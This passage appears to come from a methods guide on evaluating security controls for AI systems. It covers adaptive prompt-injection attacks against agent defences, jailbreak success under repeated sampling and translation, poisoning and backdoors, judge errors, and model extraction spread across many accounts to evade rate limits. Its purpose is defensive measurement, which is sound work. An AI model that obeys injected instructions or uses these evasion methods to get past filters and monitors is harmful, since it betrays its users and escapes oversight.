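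Take the email firm's revised limit, under which the rival's 10,000 dollars buys five accounts and 5,000 answers. Suppose that sending randomly chosen emails through the five accounts succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts. The tester, who knows that answers are the scarce resource, then trains a rough student on the first thousand answers and spends the rest on emails that the student finds hardest to sort. If 7 of 20 attempts now succeed, the firm should report 35% and withdraw its claim of one in ten. The limit may still be worth having, since 18 of 20 attempts succeeded without it. (In copying a language model, attackers can also adapt how they train the student, which "Measuring what a copied model can do" takes up.)

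### When a low score means a weak attack

An attack adapted to a control can still be weak. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that writes a new injection, observes only how often it succeeds, and revises it over six rounds. They ran it against ten defences and five models, and in several cases a defence that had looked good against fixed attacks did worse. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed injection, but 28.0% of the adapted ones got through. The success rate against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% with fixed injections to 33.4% with adapted ones.

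In other cases the adapted attack did worse than the fixed one. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and AutoDojo 52.4%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 54.5% of the time and AutoDojo 36.2%. A tester who ran only the adapted attack on Gemini would have reported 36.2%, although anyone could do better by copying a text from the benchmark. Ma and colleagues explain that they required each reported injection to be newly written so that they could measure what adaptation adds. Subtle injections get past filters more often than blunt commands do, but are less likely to make an undefended agent obey. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would use whichever works better.

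A low attack success rate under adapted attack may reflect a strong control or a weak attack, and the tester has to find out which. The tester can use the definition of S(c, B), which implies several conditions that must hold if the search for attacks was effective.

An attack used to test a control should succeed when the control is off. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks at the same budget, and the best of the four succeeded only 23.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4o-mini, less than half the rate of the fixed attack. A low success rate for such an attack is very weak evidence that a defence works. An attack can also fail because the model itself resists it. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time and AutoDojo's 1.8%. This left almost nothing for a defence to prevent, so a tester would need a stronger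 attack to learn anything about the defences.

If the candidate attacks include the fixed ones, the best adapted result must be at least as high as the best fixed result. If the reported adapted result is lower, the tester left out the fixed attacks or chose badly among the candidates.

An attack's success rate should not fall as its budget grows, because the attacker need not use the whole budget. A fall larger than chance would explain points to a fault in the search. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. These results pass the check, but the headline figure of 28.0% is too low because the success rate was still rising after six rounds. A flat curve is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against Data Sentinel, its early attempts all scored poorly, but it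 then found a few that partly worked and improved quickly. Stopping during those early attempts would have made the defence look robust. Restarting the search from different starting points helps to guard against this error, as does having people attack the defence.

Giving an attacker more information shouldn't lower its success rate either, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Yet AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues gave it the reason each injection had failed and the injection's PIGuard score. The attacking model had begun writing text that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent. A careful tester would treat the drop as a defect of the search and report the higher figure.

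Testers should also run the attack against the control that the owner has deployed. To save money, Ma and colleagues tuned their attacks on two defences, Progent and DRIFT, using a cheaper helper model inside each defence. They then measured the attacks using the model that the defences' designers had used, and note that the resulting attack success rates are lower bounds.

Comparisons between fixed and adapted attacks can also overstate the effect of adaptation. He and colleagues tested seven defences with fixed attacks and six adapted ones. On one small model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adapted ones. Adapted attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had low rates under fixed attacks. But the fixed rates come from 420 cases and the adapted rates from only 40, which the researchers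 chose from the vulnerable ones because running every adapted attack on all the cases would have required too many resources. Part of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases. Comparison with the undefended model is more informative. One adapted attack succeeded against it 57.5% of the time, so a defence with a 50.0% rate prevented very little.

Some defences, such as CaMeL, do withstand attack. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone and checks where the information in each action came from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. With GPT-4o-mini, neither the fixed attack nor AutoDojo ever succeeded against it. This result is easier to believe because both attacks succeeded more than half the time with no defence, and because CaMeL's design explains why rewording an attack should not help. ("Calculating the reduction in attack success" covers what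 zero successes can prove.) However, the agent completed 26.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without it. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL out of their tests because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases.

He et al. report that each of six adapted attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check each action against the user's request. They are well placed to know RETA's weaknesses but have less reason than an outsider to look for other attacks, so the result needs confirmation from outside researchers motivated to break it.

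### Is the informed attacker realistic?

The main objection to adapted tests is that few real attackers resemble the testers. Ma and colleagues argue that *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, shows whether a defence can be broken in principle by an attacker with full knowledge of the design, ample resources and, in some of the reported results, feedback from human experts and the defence's internal scores. An owner deciding what to install may care more about attackers who have none of these advantages. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break, and they accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

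A traditional principle in security is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works, as Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for military ciphers in 1883. Designs become public through papers, documentation and former employees, and an owner cannot easily tell when that has happened. If a rate limit is published, even a casual attacker can look it up.

Attackers can also succeed with much less knowledge than the objection implies. The contest participants did not know which defences, if any, they faced, and they broke every combination, though they could watch the agent's reasoning as it worked. AutoDojo's attacker could see only which of its attacks succeeded, and it still got more than a quarter of its injections past PIGuard.

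A more practical difficulty is that failed attempts in these studies only use up the attacker's budget. A real provider might close an account after three suspicious requests, while the search typically needed 46 queries to find its first success against PIGuard. An attacker could try to avoid detection by practising elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues took pages tuned against one model and tried them, unchanged, on agents running two others. Between 83.9% and 94.7% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of agent. However, they had selected pages that had already worked, and the new agents had the same defences, so the attacker would still need a copy of the defence to practise on. That is easy to get for a filter that anyone can download, but much harder for a provider's private system for linking accounts. Tests of such a system should therefore include the consequences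 of failed attempts in the attacker's budget.

Defenders can adapt too, so a test result may not stay valid for long. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the attacks' success rate on the original, unchanged pages fell from around 90% to zero. The detector also began flagging harmless pop-ups, 38.9% of them for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The zero was measured on pages the detector had learned from, so the attacker would need a chance to adapt again before anyone could tell how much the retraining had achieved.

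An owner who doubts that attackers know a control's design can run the evaluation twice on the same budget, once with testers who know the design and once with testers who don't. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time with informed testers and 76% with uninformed ones, so keeping the design secret would have lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but the design was already public.

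## Calculating the reduction in attack success

An adapted evaluation counts the attacks that succeed with the control off and with it on. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts each way, and 60 succeed without the control and 45 with it. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two success rates, 15 percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the rate without the control, 15/60, or 25%. A fall from 4% to 3% is also a relative reduction of 25%, but it prevents one success per hundred attempts instead of fifteen, so a tester should report both reductions and the counts behind them.

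Another 100 attempts each way would give slightly different counts, so the reduction needs an interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Let p₀ be the success rate in n₀ attempts without the control, and p₁ the rate in n₁ attempts with it. If the attempts are independent, the interval for the absolute reduction is approximately

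(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁)

In the example, the square root is 0.07, and the interval for the absolute reduction runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. A similar calculation on the logarithms of the rates puts the relative reduction between 2% and 43%. The control probably reduces attack success, but with these counts, it could be nearly useless or could prevent two in five successful attacks.

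Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many attempts. With 400 attempts each way and the same rates, the interval would run from 8 to 22 points. Small tests can also miss a real effect. If the true rates are 60% and 45%, a test with 100 attempts each way fails to find a statistically significant difference about four times in ten. Tests must be much larger when attacks rarely succeed. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 attempts each way.

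Training that many student models is impractical. In the email firm's test, 18 of 20 attempts succeeded without the revised limit and 7 of 20 succeeded with it, a fall of 55 percentage points. The formula above is unreliable for so few attempts, but Newcombe's method, which is meant for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 73 points. Because the effect is so large, 20 attempts with the limit and 20 without it are enough to show that it helps.

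### When no attack succeeds

If every attempt fails, the formula gives a success rate of zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The tester should instead work out how high the true rate could be without making such a run of failures surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. For 0 successes in 30 attempts, the bound is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer, 10%. Kaur points out that after 0 successes in 520 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57% by the exact calculation.

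The email firm claimed that at most one attempt in ten would succeed. To support that claim with 95% confidence, it would need at least 29 attempts with no successes. With its first limit, it saw 2 successes in 20 attempts, an observed rate of 10% that is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. Likewise, CaMeL's result of zero successful prompt injections means little without the number of cases tested.

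These bounds hold only for independent attempts. A tester who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the last, has made one attempt, and Kaur considers counting the probes separately the most likely misuse of the method. One failed campaign can still be informative. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a useless control and 10% of the time against a good one, a failure is nine times as likely with the good control. If it would succeed 85% of the time even against the good control, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely, and the tester has learned little. The tester can estimate the success rate against a useless control from the runs with the control off. The rate against a good control is a matter of judgement, so the tester should state the value assumed.

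### Single tries and whole campaigns

Many published success rates count single prompts instead of attempts with a full budget. To keep the two apart, call the smaller unit a try and the whole effort a campaign. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a control cuts p from 10% to 1%.

| Tries in the campaign | Campaigns that succeed without the control | Campaigns that succeed with it | Absolute reduction |
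|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 36 points |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 70 points |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 37 points |
| 300 | almost 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The relative reduction per try is 90% in every row, but 95% of attackers still succeed when each has 300 tries. An owner who reads only the 90% figure would wrongly expect nine attackers in ten to fail.

Repeating a harmful request can elicit a harmful answer even without any clever attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B in their original wording. The model produced no harmful answers when they made each request once, but when they made each one 100 times, half the requests got at least one answer that an automated judge counted as harmful.

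The formula assumes that every target is equally hard. If attacks always succeed against one target in ten and never against the other nine, the average success rate per try is 10%, but 300 tries at each target still defeat only one in ten. Extrapolating separately for each target avoids this error but can underestimate the risk to targets that attacks rarely defeat. A target with a true success rate of 0.5% per try will probably survive 100 tries, so the tester estimates its rate as zero and predicts that it will survive any number of tries. But 1,000 tries would succeed against it 99% of the time.

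Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the size of this error on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Predictions for 1,000 tries, made target by target from 100 tries each, were wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average. The researchers then fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how success rates vary from one request to another. It leads to a simple rule for extrapolating from n tries to N:

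S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

S(n) is the share of targets on which the attack succeeds within n tries, and α comes from the fitted curve. If the attack succeeds on 80% of targets within 100 tries and α is 0.4, it should succeed on about 92% within 1,000. This rule's average error was 1.7 percentage points. The fitted α applies only to one attack, model and set of requests, so a tester who changes any of them must fit it again.

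Real attackers also learn from their failures, which breaks the assumption of independence. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proves that the formula still gives an upper bound on their chance of success if p is the success rate of the best possible single try. No try can then have a better chance than p, whatever the attacker has learned, so the chance that all k tries fail is at least (1 − p)ᵏ. But testers usually measure the average success rate per try, and an attacker who improves with practice can exceed a prediction based on that average.

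### When added cost is the better measure

In the last row of the table, the control barely changes the outcome, but it raises the expected number of tries needed for a success, 1/p, from 10 to 100. Suppose each failed try gets the attacker's account closed, and a new one costs $50. The attacker should then expect to lose 9 accounts, worth $450, without the control and 99 accounts, worth $4,950, with it. If a success is worth $1,000, the control makes the attack unprofitable.

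More tries also make an attacker easier to spot. *LaCache* (2026) analyses a defence for a cache that stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. The attacker tries to fill the cache with misleading entries. Each entry had about a 0.4% chance of passing the defence's checks, so an attacker would need about 164 entries for a 50% chance of success, enough to stand out in ordinary monitoring. The prediction closely matched a simulation, but a close match was almost guaranteed because the simulation drew its entries independently from a fixed pool.

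The number of tries an attacker needs varies widely around the average. If each try has a 1% chance of success, half of all attackers succeed within 69 tries, but one in twenty needs more than 298. Instead of the average, a tester can report the number of tries within which a given share of campaigns succeed. Feng and colleagues did this for three combinations of attack, model and judge. Breaking 95% of the requests took 484, 320 and 223 tries per request. Their predictions from 200 tries were 466, 382 and 197, which is close enough for planning.

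Added cost is the better measure when attackers can keep trying until they succeed, because nearly every campaign then succeeds with or without the control. It is most useful alongside an estimate of what success is worth to the attacker, since even a tenfold increase is too small to deter attackers if it only raises the cost from one cent to ten cents. Success within a fixed budget is the better measure when something limits the number of tries, or when a single success would do so much damage that the owner needs to know how likely it is. For model extraction, cost can be measured as the amount an attacker must spend to produce a student model that reaches the chosen threshold.

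### Matched designs and repeated training

A difference between two success rates measures the effect of a control only if everything else stayed the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, while the second had one. A 1% chance of success per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 responses, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

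Changing how many responses each attack is allowed can even reverse which attack succeeds more often. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna: rewriting the request, and wrapping it in a nested science-fiction story. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the story on 32%. The researchers then allowed each attack at most five responses per request, which was more than the story had before and far fewer than rewriting had. Rewriting's success rate fell to 16%, and the story's rose to 66%. The researchers ran each version only once and also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the new limit may not explain the whole reversal.

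In a matched design the tester uses the same targets, attacks and random seeds with the control on and off. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.) This removes differences that have nothing to do with the control, and it can narrow the interval. In the opening example, suppose the tester attacked the same 100 targets both ways:

| | Succeeds with the control | Fails with the control |
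|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the control | 42 | 18 |
| Fails without the control | 3 | 37 |

The totals are still 60 and 45, and the reduction is still 15 points. But only the 21 targets whose outcome changed contribute to the difference. If b is the number that fell only without the control, c the number that fell only with it, and n the number of targets, the interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

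With matched attempts, the estimated reduction is about 7 to 23 percentage points, compared with 1 to 29 for unmatched attempts. Matching gives the tester a much more precise estimate for the same amount of work.

An attack that adapts to the control will send different inputs when the control is present, but the tester can still use the same targets, available attack methods, budget and seeds with and without the control.

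Tests of extraction and poisoning need repeated training runs as well, because two models trained on identical data from different random starting values can behave differently. Suppose the maker of the luggage classifier trains five models on poisoned data and shows each of them 200 knives with yellow stickers. That makes 1,000 results but only five training runs. If a backdoor takes hold in one model and fails in another, the 200 results from each model will mostly agree. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of results by

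1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 results carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Training more models would add information, but showing each model more knives would add very little.

A report should state whether it counted prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts drew a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt (1.2%) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would encounter.

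### Errors in judging success

A test set can show whether a student model copies its victim or a backdoor works, but the result is subject to sampling error. A student that agrees with its victim on 89% of all emails has about one chance in six of reaching a 90% threshold on a sample of 1,000, so a tester should be wary of successes that barely reach the threshold.

When an attack aims to produce harmful text, testers usually use an automated judge to decide whether it succeeded, and the choice of judge can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers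 and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

No judge was strictest for every attack, so choosing the strictest one doesn't solve the problem. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave success rates of 62.7% for the translation attack and 0% for the science-fiction story, while the language-model judge gave 37.3% for the story. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for checking any of the three judges, so the 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate either.

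If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that the judge reports, m, as

m = t × a + f × (1 − a)

which rearranges to

a = (m − f) / (t − f)

A judge that makes the same errors with the control on and off understates the absolute reduction in attack success. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes. If the reported success rates are 60% with the control off and 45% with it on, the true rates are 62.5% and 43.75%, so the reduction is about 19 percentage points instead of 15.

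If the judge's error rates differ between two systems, the measured attack success rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed against both systems 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, it counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The gap of 14 percentage points is almost as large as the fall in the opening example, and a control that only changed the style of a model's answers could produce a similar one. Testers should therefore check a sample of answers by hand from each side of the comparison and estimate the judge's error rates separately. Uncertainty in these estimates widens the interval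 for the reduction.

Rando and colleagues warn that a filter can get a nearly perfect score if it works in much the same way as the judge. The filter then blocks the same answers that the judge would have counted as successful attacks, and the judge misses the harmful answers that the filter misses. Attacks can also mislead the judge directly, so that it records a successful attack as a failure.

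### What averages hide

A single success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the trained model to misclassify one particular input without using a trigger. They tried to make a classifier assign each of 100 photographs of planes to each of nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attacks. For each attack, they altered 1% of the training images too slightly for a person to notice and trained eight models.

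The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks had a rate close to that, since 58.67% succeeded in all eight models and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Eight models are also too few to establish that an attack always works, because eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which photographs would be hard to attack. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how consistently the models classified each photograph correctly during training. Attacks on the 50 most consistently recognised photographs of planes succeeded 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% for the 50 least consistently recognised. A model's confidence at the end of training could not replace this measure, because some photographs that it classified with near certainty were easy targets. The method failed on a harder dataset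 with 200 classes. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 65.6% of the time on photographs predicted to be hard and 25.0% of the time on those predicted to be easy. The researchers suspect that the models trained on this dataset had too few examples of each class to learn it well.

The gap between hard and easy targets also depended on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. For photographs of dogs, poisoning 1% of the data succeeded at least 96% of the time on both kinds of target. Poisoning 0.1% succeeded 26.3% of the time on hard targets and 66.2% on easy ones, a difference that testing only at 1% would have missed.

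Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, which suits a researcher who wants to know how powerful an attack is. The owner of a control has more reason to look at the easiest targets, because an attacker who can choose will pick those. Suppose an attack succeeds 94% of the time against half of the targets and 47% of the time against the other half, an average of 70.5%. One control lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. Another lowers the hard targets' rate to 7% and leaves the easy targets' rate at 94%. Both controls bring the average down to 50.5%, but an attacker who chooses the target succeeds 74% of the time against the first control and 94% against the second.

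A clean baseline also matters because a model can give the attacker's answer without being attacked. In one analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of photograph and wrong class because a model trained on clean data already gave the attacker's answer.

### The cost to legitimate users

A control that blocks or flags suspicious requests will also affect some honest customers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attack requests (its recall) and 0.1% of legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). Out of a million requests, 100 belong to attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only about 9% of the flagged requests (95 of about 1,095) belong to attacks.

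Perfect recall would hardly change this, since 100 correct alarms out of 1,100 is still about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share of correct alarms to 49%. When attacks are rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how the detector treats legitimate requests, so a tester needs a large sample of them. By the rule of three, a detector that raises no alarm on 3,000 legitimate requests may still have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. (Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of its own, which "Measuring the effect on real attackers after deployment" takes up.)

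How much the false alarms matter depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it only sends the request to staff for review, they will check about eleven requests for every real attack they find, which may be acceptable. But the campaign formula also applies to honest customers, so if a single alarm closes an account, someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests has a 63% chance of losing theirs.

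If false alarms were independent, requiring ten alarms before closing an account would spare nearly all such customers. An attacker who sent 400 extraction queries through the account would still trigger ten alarms almost at once. In practice, false alarms tend to fall on the same few people, such as a customer whose ordinary work looks like an attack. The tester should therefore measure how many legitimate accounts the control would close as well as how many requests it flags.

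## Testing a rate limit against model extraction

A rate limit can hinder model extraction only by reducing the number of answers the attacker collects. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many of the victim model's outputs the attacker obtains and partly on the computing power available to train the student. A tester therefore has to find out how many answers an attacker can still collect under the limit, and how capable a student those answers produce.

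### What the limit counts

A provider has to decide what to count, whose use to add together, and over what period. The simplest scheme counts requests per API key, the secret string a customer's program uses to identify itself. Customers can often create several keys, so one account may get several allowances. Counting per account prevents this, and counting per organisation adds up all of a company's accounts. A provider can also count per internet address. This counts ten accounts run from one computer together, but it also treats everyone in an office with a shared connection as one user, and an attacker can rent more addresses to get around the limit.

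Providers of language models often limit both requests and tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Under a limit of a million tokens a day, an attacker can collect 5,000 answers of 200 tokens, but only 200 answers of 5,000 tokens, a length that written-out reasoning can easily reach. A limit on requests is weaker when an attacker can put many questions in each one. At 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who asks the model to sort 20 emails in each request can collect 20,000 labels a day from one account.

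The period matters less. If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can send 1,000 queries just before and 1,000 just after, which a rolling count over the last 24 hours would prevent. Over a campaign of several weeks, the midnight reset gives the attacker only one extra day's allowance.

### How many answers an attacker can collect

If an attacker runs a accounts for d days, and the provider allows each account r answers a day, the attacker can collect at most

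N = a × r × d

Suppose the limit is 1,000 answers a day and the attacker wants 16 million. One account would need 16,000 days, or about 44 years. With 534 accounts the attacker needs 30 days, and with 178 accounts 90 days. The limit has turned a question of time into a question of how many accounts the attacker can get, so the next thing to work out is what they cost. If one account costs c dollars, the accounts for the whole campaign cost

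c × N / (r × d)

At $50 an account, the 534 accounts cost $26,700. At $5 they cost $2,670, and if each one requires a registered company at $2,000, they cost about $1.07 million. These prices are invented, and a tester has to find the real ones. Halving the limit doubles the attacker's cost, and so does doubling the price of an account. Honest customers face the lower limit every day but the higher price only once, when they open an account.

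Query fees can cost an attacker more than accounts. At one cent an answer, 16 million answers cost $160,000, six times as much as the accounts at $50 each. But attackers don't always pay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how proxy services that resell access to its models open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and send requests with API keys stolen from customers.

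The formula also assumes that accounts stay open for the whole campaign. If the provider closes each one after three days on average, an account yields only 3,000 answers, so the attacker needs 5,334 accounts, which cost $266,700. A rate limit is probably most useful because it gives the provider time to notice an attack. The attacker can collect at most 1,000 answers per account for each day the provider takes to notice, whereas without a limit a fast attacker could collect everything it wanted in the first few hours, before anybody had looked at the account.

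None of this helps against attacks that need few answers, such as the one on the lender's model, a method Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2016. Even if that model had 100 inputs, the attacker would need only 101 well-chosen queries, which one account can send in minutes. *Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues on production language models as a case where querying is still far cheaper than training. A limit strict enough to stop a 101-query attack would make the service useless, so the provider has to change what the model returns, for instance by withholding exact probabilities.

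### The campaigns Anthropic has disclosed

The figure of 16 million exchanges comes from the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, in which about 24,000 accounts averaged some 670 exchanges each. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI companies.

A limit of 1,000 exchanges a day would hardly have affected accounts like these. If they were active for 30 days, they averaged about 22 exchanges a day. To halve the number of exchanges the attackers collected, Anthropic would have needed a limit of about 11 a day, which an ordinary customer could use up in a morning.

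Some accounts may have been busier than average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If it used 500, each collected about 6,800 answers, so a limit of 1,000 a day would have slowed them only if they had tried to finish in less than a week. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to spread the load. A limit would also have counted the unrelated customers' requests that the proxy services mixed in, so it would have restricted these accounts somewhat more than the average of 670 implies.

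Later campaigns differ widely in how hard they worked each account. The last column of this table is arithmetic on Anthropic's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, peak day, 2026 | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days in 2026 | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

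A limit of 400 a day would have cut Alibaba's peak by more than half if Alibaba had been unable to add accounts. But it probably could have added them, since it quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. No limit that customers would tolerate could have affected Moonshot's accounts.

The counts are Anthropic's own, and they cover only the campaigns it detected. They don't measure how many would-be attackers gave up when they hit a rate limit, because those people never ran a campaign that could be counted.

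### The test, in order

The owner first states the claim, including how much money and time the attacker has. The test has five steps, starting with those that need the fewest resources, because a failure in an early step can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Check enforcement. The tester sends queries up to the limit and beyond it, and confirms that the refusals start where they should. She repeats this with two keys on one account, with several emails packed into one request, and with hundreds of requests sent at the same moment, since a counter that updates slowly can let many of them through.

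2. Test whether the limit applies across linked accounts and routes. The tester opens accounts in small groups, each sharing one trait, such as a payment card, an internet address, a device or a set of prompts, and records which groups the provider treats as one customer. Then she opens a group that shares nothing, and records what each of those accounts cost in money and hours. That is the price to put into the formula. She also looks for other routes to the same model. The networks that Anthropic describes spread their traffic over its API and third-party cloud platforms, and a limit on one route does nothing about the other.

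3. Plot the student's ability against the query budget. The tester trains students on, say, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 answers, several times at each budget, and keeps the best attack at each one. The plot needs two more values: the score of the same student before it has seen any answers, and the score of the victim.

4. Find where the limit falls on the curve. The accounts that the attacker can afford, multiplied by the limit and the number of days, give the budget with the control on. The tester compares the student's ability at that point with its ability at the budget the same attacker would have with the control off.

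5. Measure the harm to heavy legitimate users. The tester applies the limit to old logs and counts the customers it would have stopped, and how often.

For the firm that sells email sorting, the third step might give this curve, using emails chosen at random:

| Answers collected | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 87% |
| 20,000 | 92% |
| 50,000 | 93% |

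How much a limit helps depends on how many answers the attacker could get without it. Cutting a rival from 50,000 answers to 20,000 lowers the average student's score by one percentage point. Cutting it from 20,000 to 5,000 lowers the score by five points, which takes it below the firm's threshold of 90%. The firm's revised limit allows 1,000 answers per account, so a rival that can afford five accounts gets 5,000, on the part of the curve where the number of answers still strongly affects the score. That is why the limit helped in the earlier test, although a rival who picked its emails carefully still succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. The tester should plot that rival's curve too, since it lies higher.

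For the fifth step, suppose 60 customers joined the firm last year and 9 of them sent more than 1,000 emails in their first month. The revised limit would have held back 15% of new customers, probably the most valuable ones, since customers with a lot of email have the most reason to pay for sorting it. The firm could exempt customers who ask and can show who they are, but the second step would then have to cover the exemption as a possible route for attackers. Anthropic reports that attackers setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its provisions for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has since tightened verification for all three.

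A test of the provider's own accounts can miss attackers who buy transcripts of other people's exchanges with the model. Proxy services often save the exchanges that pass through them, and Anthropic says that some laboratories buy these transcripts. Adjusting the limit won't prevent this, because the questions came from ordinary users, each perhaps well below the limit. The price of the transcripts still belongs in the comparison, because it limits what a well-informed attacker would pay for accounts.

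### What happened when researchers varied the query budget

Plotting the curve takes the most work, so published curves would be useful if they applied to other models. When a classifier is trained from scratch to copy another, more answers from the original usually make a better copy. In the experiment by Shafran and colleagues, five times as many answers raised the copy's accuracy from 79% to 92%. Newer results for language models are quite different.

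Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran four extraction attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The victim was Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the student was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The attacks differ in how they choose queries and use the answers:

- SeqKD takes queries from a fixed pool and trains the student directly on the victim's answers.
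- SODA starts from the SeqKD student and trains it further to prefer the victim's answers to its own.
- Model Leeching puts the queries into templates and keeps only the answer text that it parses out of each response.
- QEDKS writes most of its own queries, expanding a few seed questions with templates and follow-ups.

The researchers trained a new student for each attack and budget and measured its average accuracy on six public tests of science, general knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

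| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% |

With a hundred times as many queries, two attacks did about as well as before and two did worse. The changes of about half a point for SeqKD and SODA are too small to interpret, because each average has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way from the number of test questions alone, and each figure comes from one training run. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, SeqKD scores 58.29% with the same pair of models and the same 1,000 queries, so something other than the number of queries can evidently change the result by almost three points.

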